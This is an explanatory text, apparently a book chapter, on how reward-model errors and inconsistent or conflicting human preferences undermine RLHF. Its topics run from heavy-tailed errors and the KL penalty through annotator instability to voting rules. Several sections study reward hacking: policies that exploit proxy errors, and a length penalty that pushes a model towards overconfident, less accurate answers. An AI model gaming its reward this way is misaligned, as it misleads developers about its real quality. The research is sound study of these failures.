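The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that it can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. They write the proxy as V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

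Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy could produce such responses 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behave exactly like π_base. This would raise its average proxy score by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. It could gain the same 10 points by producing errors above a million once in every 100,000 responses, and the divergence would then be 0.0003. With even larger and rarer errors, a policy can reach any average score while keeping the KL divergence close to zero. Nearly all its responses are still the ones that π_base would have written, so true quality hardly changes. If the errors were normally distributed instead, raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1 per cent would require a divergence of about 5,000.

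Kwa and colleagues also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as λ falls. The 10-point flaw was an example of this.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of the samples looked roughly normally distributed. A search for token strings with extreme rewards found one that scored about two points above average, but it was very improbable. Writing it 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently.

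If errors are usually light-tailed, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality. Selection can then fail even if errors average out to zero at every level of quality. For example, if only middling responses have large errors, as often negative as positive, the highest scores will go almost entirely to middling responses, however strict the selection. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

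A different penalty can help when errors are heavy-tailed. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses whose probability has risen a lot. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 for the first policy above and 18.4 for the second, so seeking out rarer errors now receives a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty limits how far the proxy can rise.

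### Errors that help

Not every error in a reward does damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that an error can be harmful, harmless or helpful depending on what the policy already tends to write. They analyse a simplified form of reinforcement learning with a single prompt. In the simplest case, each training step pushes a response up or down in proportion to

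π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

Training barely changes the probability of a response that the policy almost never writes, so an error in that response's reward makes little difference. An error is also usually harmless if a poor response's reward stays below average, because training still makes the response less likely.

The helpful errors give mediocre responses too little reward. Suppose the best response deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts by writing them 1, 30 and 69 per cent of the time. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards a response is its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.372, for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.0144, for the best one. The policy soon writes the mediocre response nearly every time, and then progress almost stops. If the reward model wrongly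 gave the mediocre response −1, the policy would move straight to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. Some moderate errors are harmful for the same reason. A bad response wrongly given 0.8 can hold up training even though it never outscores the best one.

This is consistent with the formula for the exact solution, which gives the endpoint of training but not how long training takes to reach it. The delay matters in practice. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once, where one might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half the reward for following either could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both could teach it both. When the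 two were about equally easy, either reward tended to work.

These results also cast doubt on the usual test of a reward model, which is the share of comparisons it ranks correctly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and tried a version of the test that ignores errors their theory counts as harmless. This version usually predicted training results better than the original, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4.

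### Fixing one error can make another worse

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long answers can subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this while training a small Llama model, with a deduction of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. As the deduction grew, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its score on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have concluded that the penalty worked. In the runs without a deduction, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the length penalty caused the changes.

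Lamparth and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Caveats such as "I may be wrong about this" make an answer longer, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. When length is penalised, dropping the caveats therefore raises the score both by shortening the answer and by making it sound more confident. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto another.

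Developers usually test such a correction by running the new reward model on a fixed collection of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably tell a real improvement from a substitution, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the collection. The trained policy may write responses unlike any in the collection, and what it writes also depends on the starting policy. Developers therefore need to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure its other habits as well as the one they meant to fix. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it had worked.

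### When there is no gold standard

Lamparth and colleagues could detect the loss of accuracy because trivia questions have right answers. The other studies also had a standard separate from the proxy. Khattar and colleagues had an accurate simulator, and Kwa and colleagues assumed that V exists. The teams of Gao, Aouad and Shang each used a reward model as the gold standard in their experiments, so every response had exactly one true score.

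Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, explain why they needed such a standard. They measured over-optimisation in 14 reward models and chose mathematics because accuracy gave them a clear objective, which let them set aside people's lack of agreement about what they prefer. Elsewhere, they write, that lack of agreement might make it impossible to build a truly effective reward model. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want.

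Some of the analysis still applies without a gold standard. A reward model can be bad at predicting which letter of condolence readers will choose, and we can detect this by comparing its predictions with new readers' choices. Lambert describes a related check by Anthropic, which split its preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy with both. If only the score from the reward model used in training keeps rising, the policy is exploiting quirks of that model. But if the annotators in both halves were too easily impressed by long answers, both scores would rise together and the check would miss the problem.

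The rest of the analysis needs V, the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as the true objective minus the proxy, so without a true objective the gap is undefined. Nobody can then say whether the errors have heavy tails, or at what point in training quality began to fall. A developer could ask readers to judge the letters again after each round of training and treat their votes as the gold standard. For that to work, a reader who sees the same two letters twice would have to choose the same one, and the votes of readers who disagree would have to combine into a single score.

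## When one person's judgements do not form a preference

People who judge the same two responses twice do not always choose the same one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged pairs of responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Random choices would match about 50 per cent of the time.

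Ten people is a small sample, and such results are also hard to interpret because different patterns of preference can produce the same rate of agreement. If someone picks the option they prefer with probability p each time, their two judgements agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. These people may have had a mild preference in every pair and followed it four times out of five. Or they may have had a firm preference in 36 per cent of the pairs and no preference in the rest, where they chose at random, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. In that case, nearly two-thirds of the comparisons contain no information about what anyone likes.

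### What a reward model takes for granted

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF depends on three assumptions: each person has a preference between the responses, the annotation task captures it, and combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The first two can fail even with a single annotator.

If a person has a preference and the question captures it, their answer should stay nearly the same when only the conditions change, such as the wording of the question, the order of the responses or the time of asking. Ordinary preference data can't show whether it does, because annotators rarely judge the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that these assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, especially when one response is clearly better, but are more doubtful about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

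### Answers that depend on the question

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many people had no stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues give the usual explanation, that people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Even well-informed people give them on questions they have not considered.

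A person may also have relevant views but put them together into a judgement only when somebody asks. Psychologists call the result a *constructed preference*, and it can depend on details of the question. Framing is one example, for which Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. People choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" than when they read "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

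The form of the answer also matters. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with about the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

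The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 then asked a higher price for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and these ratings were just as high when they later reversed, so indifference does not explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the chance of losing. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The difference between the two possible losses predicted people's choices but not their prices, and the reverse was true of the ratio of the two possible winnings. The reversals persisted when 14 students played for real money. Afterwards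 the researchers pressed 11 of them to make their answers consistent, and two refused to change anything. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by the same researchers, found the reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

Annotators also work in both formats, comparing two responses in some projects and scoring each response in others. If the format changes what readers attend to, they might choose the plainer of two condolence letters when they see them side by side but give the more ornate one a higher score when they see each letter alone. The experiments with bets show that this is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens with text.

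### Choices that run in a circle

If a reward model scores letter A above B and B above C, it must also score A above C. Preferences with this property are *transitive*. A rule that seems reasonable can produce preferences that are not transitive. For example, a reader might prefer the warmer of two letters unless it is much longer, and then prefer the shorter one. If A is the longest and warmest letter, C is the shortest and coolest, and B is in between, the reader may choose A over B and B over C, but C over A.

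Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce this pattern. Across the series, the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the chance as a coloured part of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better odds when they were far apart.

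Eight students compared each pair 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose each gamble over the next in the series between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15 per cent of the time. Tversky counted a preference only when a student chose one gamble more than half the time, so that occasional slips would not matter. Six of the eight students still had circular preferences, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five. But Tversky had picked these eight from a group of 18 because they had shown signs of the pattern in an earlier session. The experiment was meant to test whether circular preferences can occur, and we can't use it to estimate how common they are.

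No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce circular preferences. If the reader of the three letters follows each preference 80 per cent of the time, the best fit gives all three letters the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing on circular preferences. Their own model, which represents each response by several numbers instead of one, predicted them almost perfectly. Even with perfect predictions, a developer would not know which letter the policy should write, because each of the three loses to another.

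Researchers still dispute whether individuals have circular preferences. Ranyard and Taylor write in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky but later work cast doubt on the evidence. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober re-examined data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies, and argued that unambiguous evidence is lacking. *Testing Transitivity* describes one difficulty, which is that a person's preferences may change during an experiment. Suppose someone ranks three gambles ABC for a third of the sessions, BCA for another third and CAB for the rest. This person's preferences are transitive at every moment, but over the whole experiment the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. (A majority vote among three people with these rankings would produce the same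 circle.) A reward model trained on all the sessions would also fail on this person, since it has only one score for each gamble.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which the same annotator had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four kinds:

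| Kind of answer | Example, with one annotator's scores | Cases | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
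| Measurement artefact | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it in training |

A *measurement artefact* is an answer that comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator not reading the response. The four cases of this kind resemble the errors of a faulty checker. A response that only repeats the prompt is a failure whatever score it gets, so a developer can find and correct a mistaken score. A non-attitude has no correct score to recover. A constructed preference is somewhere in between. The annotator may have sincerely found the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced at one time and evasive at another.

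Genuine preferences should survive a change of wording, stay stable over time and predict what people do. The table includes only cases where the scores conflicted, so genuine preferences look rare in it, and it can't show what share of all annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers also used their own judgement to sort the cases. They generally called an inconsistency a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that group. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

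Repeating a question also fails to reveal when an annotator consistently interprets it differently from the developer. For example, an annotator might always take "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Their scores could be perfectly stable and still train the reward model to favour the wrong quality.

### How often scores shift

Ghafouri and colleagues estimated how common inconsistency is by comparing scores that the same person gave to similar prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning. Besides PRISM, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs from PRISM (19.9 per cent) and in 240 of 673 pairs from PluriHarms (35.7 per cent).

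Neither figure measures instability directly. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the others the annotator may have liked one response more. The PRISM rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers counted, and it was 54.9 per cent in a much larger pool with the same similarity threshold. The average gap across the original 683 pairs was 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with only a fifth of them differing by 15 or more.

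The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each scored by up to 100 people. The researchers expected one prompt to score higher in four of the pairs. The other three are more informative because the researchers judged that both prompts made the same request in different words. In those three pairs, 29 per cent of people's scores differed by more than 15 points between the two prompts, and 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

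### Does the noise average out?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that the Bradley–Terry model never required people to be consistent. Economists have long used *random-utility* models, in which a response has a fixed value u(y) for a person and each judgement adds a random error. The person chooses whichever response has the higher total at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing y over y' is σ(u(y) − u(y')), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If someone chooses the same letter 80 per cent of the time, the reward gap between the two letters is about 1.4 points, and with enough judgements the errors average out. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They agree that choosing A in 75 per cent of contexts can show a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable.

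The reply works only if the errors don't push the average away from the value developers want to measure. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of it on their bets. In their "null model", a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and choosing and pricing each have their own error rate. To fit the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can never exceed 0.25. At p = 0.5, where the model comes closest, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. But the students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 per cent.

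Noise could still explain such a lopsided result. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, imagine 100 people whose underlying preferences are transitive. They choose equally often between a safer and a riskier bet, and on average they value both at the same sum of money, but their choices about the riskier bet are more variable. When the alternative to a bet is a somewhat larger sum, they still take the riskier bet 27 per cent of the time and the safer one 7 per cent. About 12 or 13 of the 100 would then choose the riskier bet over the money, the money over the safer bet, and the safer bet over the riskier one. Only two or three would make the opposite three choices.

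Loomes and Pogrebna therefore estimated each person's values from repeated choices. They had 101 people choose between a bet and sure amounts from £4 to £12, four times for each amount, and took the bet's value to be the amount at which the person would choose the bet half the time. They did this for a safer bet and a riskier one, and also had everyone choose between the two bets eight times. The estimated values contradicted the person's usual choice for only 10 of the 101. But when asked to state values directly, the same people made the familiar reversals. Random utility thus describes repeated choices well but can't reconcile them with stated prices. More data would make the rankings from choices and from prices more precise, but the two would still disagree.

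Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so averaging everyone's scores would not cancel their influence. They simulated panels of five people, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. An appendix gives 17 changed verdicts with panels from the more consistent half and 11 with panels from the other half, but doesn't show how these counts produce the 18.6 per cent.

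This is weaker evidence against the noise explanation than it looks, because nobody in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice. PluriHarms measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, relative to the variation in random sets of that person's scores. One annotator might score every question about medicines between 80 and 90. Another might score questions about safe doses near 10 and questions about poisoning someone near 90. The second annotator would probably count as less consistent and have a lower average, but might give the same scores a year later.

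The three pairs of reworded prompts offer a better test. In one pair, both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and the other from someone studying security testing. More than a fifth of annotators scored the two over 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so these differences cancelled out. A similar share scored the nuclear reactor prompts over 30 points apart, but those averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Random error can't easily explain that gap. Either the wording changed people's judgement, or they saw a real difference missed by the single researcher who decided which pairs were equivalent. If the wording is responsible, asking more people would only measure each average more precisely, and the reward would still depend on which wording the developer used.

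Non-attitudes can also average out. If annotators with no opinion choose at random, the reward gap will approach zero as their answers accumulate, and training will not change the policy. But a habit they share will not average out. Suppose they pick the longer of two letters 55 per cent of the time because it looks like more work. The reward gap is only 0.2 points, but a policy that starts out writing both letters equally often will write the longer one 88 per cent of the time after training with λ = 0.1.

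Developers could detect some of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8 per cent of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers could also give annotators an "unsure" option. Screening people by background would not help much, since age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms. Nobody has yet shown that leaving out unstable answers produces a better reward model, because Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one. A fair test would need to compare reward models with human judgements that people repeat when asked again.

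## Many people, one score

One person's judgements can change with the wording of a question or the day it is asked. But even if every reader had a fixed ranking of the possible responses and always answered according to it, readers could still disagree with each other.

Suppose Ana ranks three condolence letters A, B, C from best to worst, Bob ranks them B, C, A, and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B (Ana and Carla), two prefer B to C (Ana and Bob), and two prefer C to A (Bob and Carla). This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described the problem.

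A reward model that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible, as it was for a single reader with circular preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) quantify this conflict in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a gap of log 2, or about 0.69 points, so the three gaps around the cycle should add up to about 2.08. But (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) is always zero. The best fit again gives all three letters the same score. Collecting more data would not help, because these three people have already given complete and consistent answers.

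In practice, randomness in training will probably leave one option with a slightly higher score, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. If letter A leads by 0.3 points, a policy that starts out writing all three letters equally often will write A about 91 per cent of the time after training with λ = 0.1, although two of the three readers prefer C to A.

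### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward model give a higher score, by any margin, to whichever response the majority prefers. They prove that, if no vote is exactly tied, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The three letters show why a cycle rules it out. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and the scores can follow it.

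Checking for cycles of three is enough. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If a majority also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority instead prefers A to C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

With three responses there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues chose at random what share of the population held each one, and about 6 per cent of these populations had a cycle. A larger set of responses contains many more groups of three. For n responses and at least three people, they prove that

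P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

The proof assumes that each person draws a strict ranking at random, independently of everyone else. In the simplest version, which voting theorists call *impartial culture*, all rankings are equally likely, as if people had no tastes in common. The second, the *Luce model*, allows some shared taste by giving each response a weight. Each person picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits no matter how many responses there are.

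These assumptions make the result less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks y above y' is w(y)/(w(y) + w(y')), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with r = log w, so a reward model fits the population as a whole perfectly. The cycles appear because a limited number of people rank more and more responses, many with similar weights, and chance decides the close votes. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, asking enough people would eliminate the cycles. (Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as if adding annotators made cycles more likely, but it is about adding responses.) Groups with systematically different tastes, like those of Ana, Bob and Carla, could produce cycles that remain however many people vote, and the theorem gives no estimate of how common those cycles are.

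A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 per cent of the vote. A response that beats every other by majority vote is a *Condorcet winner*, and a policy that always writes it is unaffected by the cycle among the rest.

Experiments so far suggest that cycles are real but explain only part of what reward models get wrong. The preference model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a component for cycles to the usual scores. It did better than a Bradley–Terry model on a standard test of reward models, but the gain they highlight, for one small model, was only 1.23 per cent. Dong and colleagues studied collections of judgements about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Giving the reward model a more detailed representation of each item helped it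 tell more items apart, but also exposed more inconsistencies that no set of scores could fit. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Bradley–Terry as a voting rule

Even when there is no cycle, a reward model may rank two responses in the opposite order from the majority, because fitting the Bradley–Terry model to mixed opinions amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

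Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the two rankings are the same. It assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. If training raises r(y) a little, the loss changes in proportion to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

The first term is the predicted share of votes for y against z, and the second is the actual share. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can reduce the loss, so this average must be zero. That gives

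Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show what this can lead to with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank the colours red, green, blue. The other three rank them blue, red, green. Counting the votes for each colour against each rival gives:

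| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Blue beats each rival by 3 votes to 2 and is the first choice of a majority, but red has the highest Borda score. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores red about 0.31 points higher than blue. It predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but only 40 per cent do. If a policy starts by giving all three answers equally often, it will answer "red" about 95 per cent of the time after training with λ = 0.1.

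If nobody had asked about green, blue would have won by 3 votes to 2. Including green changes the winner, even though green can't be the best answer because all five people rank it below red.

Red wins because it is everyone's first or second choice, while two people put blue last. The Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and Halpern and colleagues repeat a classic criticism that this can favour bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may sound like "the safe average" partly for this reason, as well as because developers train them to be cautious. A letter that tells a funny story about the colleague's father might be the favourite of three readers in five but seem tasteless to the other two. It could lose to a conventional letter that nobody minds.

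Whether that is a mistake depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't show. If the three people who prefer blue like red almost as much, and the other two can't stand blue, red is a sensible compromise. But if the three dislike red and the other two barely care, blue is better.

Real reward models can do worse than the Borda count because they compute all the scores with one set of parameters, instead of giving each response its own score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that add up fixed features of a response, each multiplied by a learned weight. They proved that such a model can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because the model is fitted to all the comparisons at once, so it may get one pair wrong in order to fit the others better. The proof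 does not establish how often this happens with real annotators.

### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score depends on which alternatives a response is compared with, so adding copies of a response can change the result. Suppose the colour question offers four almost identical shades of red, and people split evenly between any two of them. Each shade gets 2 votes against blue, 5 against green and 2.5 against each of the other three shades, for a total of 14.5. Blue gets 3 votes against each of the four shades and 3 against green, for a total of 15. Blue now wins, although people's preferences between red, blue and green are unchanged.

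Voting theorists call such copies *clones*. They are likely to be common in RLHF because a language model often gives the same answer in many slightly different wordings. The number of versions of each answer in the comparisons then depends on what the model tends to generate and has little to do with what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tested this with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared about food, art and romance to different degrees. With the original set of descriptions, the reward model scored those about romance highest on average. After the researchers added near-duplicates, it scored those about art highest instead.

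Procaccia and colleagues address this by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space and weight it by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. For example, responses at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that, with these weights, adding a close enough copy hardly changes the rewards. In the Paris experiment, the scores stayed roughly the same.

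The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it does not show how often clones cause problems in practice. The remedy also requires deciding which responses count as similar. Two letters that differ by one word may be close together in the space even if that word is the name of the colleague's father.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If the trouble comes from squeezing votes into scores, developers can try to do without scores. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method from Google DeepMind, works in three steps:

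1. Developers train a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. It treats each pair separately, so it can represent a cycle.
2. They use it to compare whole policies. P(π ≻ π') is the chance that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'.
3. They look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent, which means solving max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

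In practice, the model trains against responses from versions of itself, and a KL penalty keeps the policies close to π_base.

An opponent can always copy the policy and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee itself more than half. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that the solution does win at least half the time against any other policy that gives one response per prompt. Two copies of the solution form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone.

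For the letters that Ana, Bob and Carla ranked, let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the policy writes A, B and C. Identical letters count as a draw, worth half a win. The policy's chances of winning are then:

- against an opponent that always writes A: a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3
- against one that always writes B: 2a/3 + b/2 + c/3
- against one that always writes C: a/3 + 2b/3 + c/2

All three must be at least 1/2. They add up to 3/2, so each must equal exactly 1/2. The first equation then gives b = c and the second gives a = c, so the policy writes each letter a third of the time. An opponent that mixes letters can't do better, because its result is an average of these three.

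These shares come from the strategy of the game, and they need not give each reader a fair share. Suppose that 20 of 100 readers rank the letters in the order A, B, C, 40 rank them B, C, A, and the other 40 rank them C, A, B. Majorities of 60 prefer A to B and B to C, and 80 prefer C to A. The same calculation now gives 20 per cent A, 60 per cent B and 20 per cent C. B and C are each the favourite of 40 readers, but the policy writes B three times as often as C. A model trained to imitate the readers' first choices would write B and C equally often.

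The mixing also stops when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the policy then writes the winning response every time. In the colour example it always answers "blue", so the two people who put blue last only ever get their last choice. Liu and colleagues still see Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because they find that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three people, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But this finding assumes random rankings, as their result on cycles does, and would not apply to a real majority with a settled favourite.

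Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning approximates *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule from the 1960s that picks the winner by a weighted random draw. Adding exact copies of a response does not change how often this rule picks the other responses. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies can still change how often it does, however close they are to the original, so Nash learning does not fully solve the problem of clones.

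### How much usefulness gets lost

Neither method observes how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this can cost. They assume that each person has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses y over y' with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(y')))

Here β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. With β = 1, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 73 per cent of the time. With β = 10, a difference in value of 0.1 is enough to produce the same 73 per cent, while a difference of 0.5 produces 99.3 per cent and a difference of 1 almost 100. A large β therefore makes choices more reliable but makes it hard to tell a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

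The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is the best possible, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose β = 10 and there are a hundred letters. One reader in a hundred values letter A at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining readers value A at 0 and every other letter at 0.002. When A is compared with another letter, the strong preference of the few almost exactly offsets the slight preference of the rest, and the vote splits evenly. Votes between the other letters also split evenly, so the data can't distinguish A from the rest. But A's average utility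 is 0.01, while any other letter's is about 0.002. A policy that picks a letter at random gets about a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds, leaving aside terms that become negligible as β grows:

| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least β/2 | At least β/2 |
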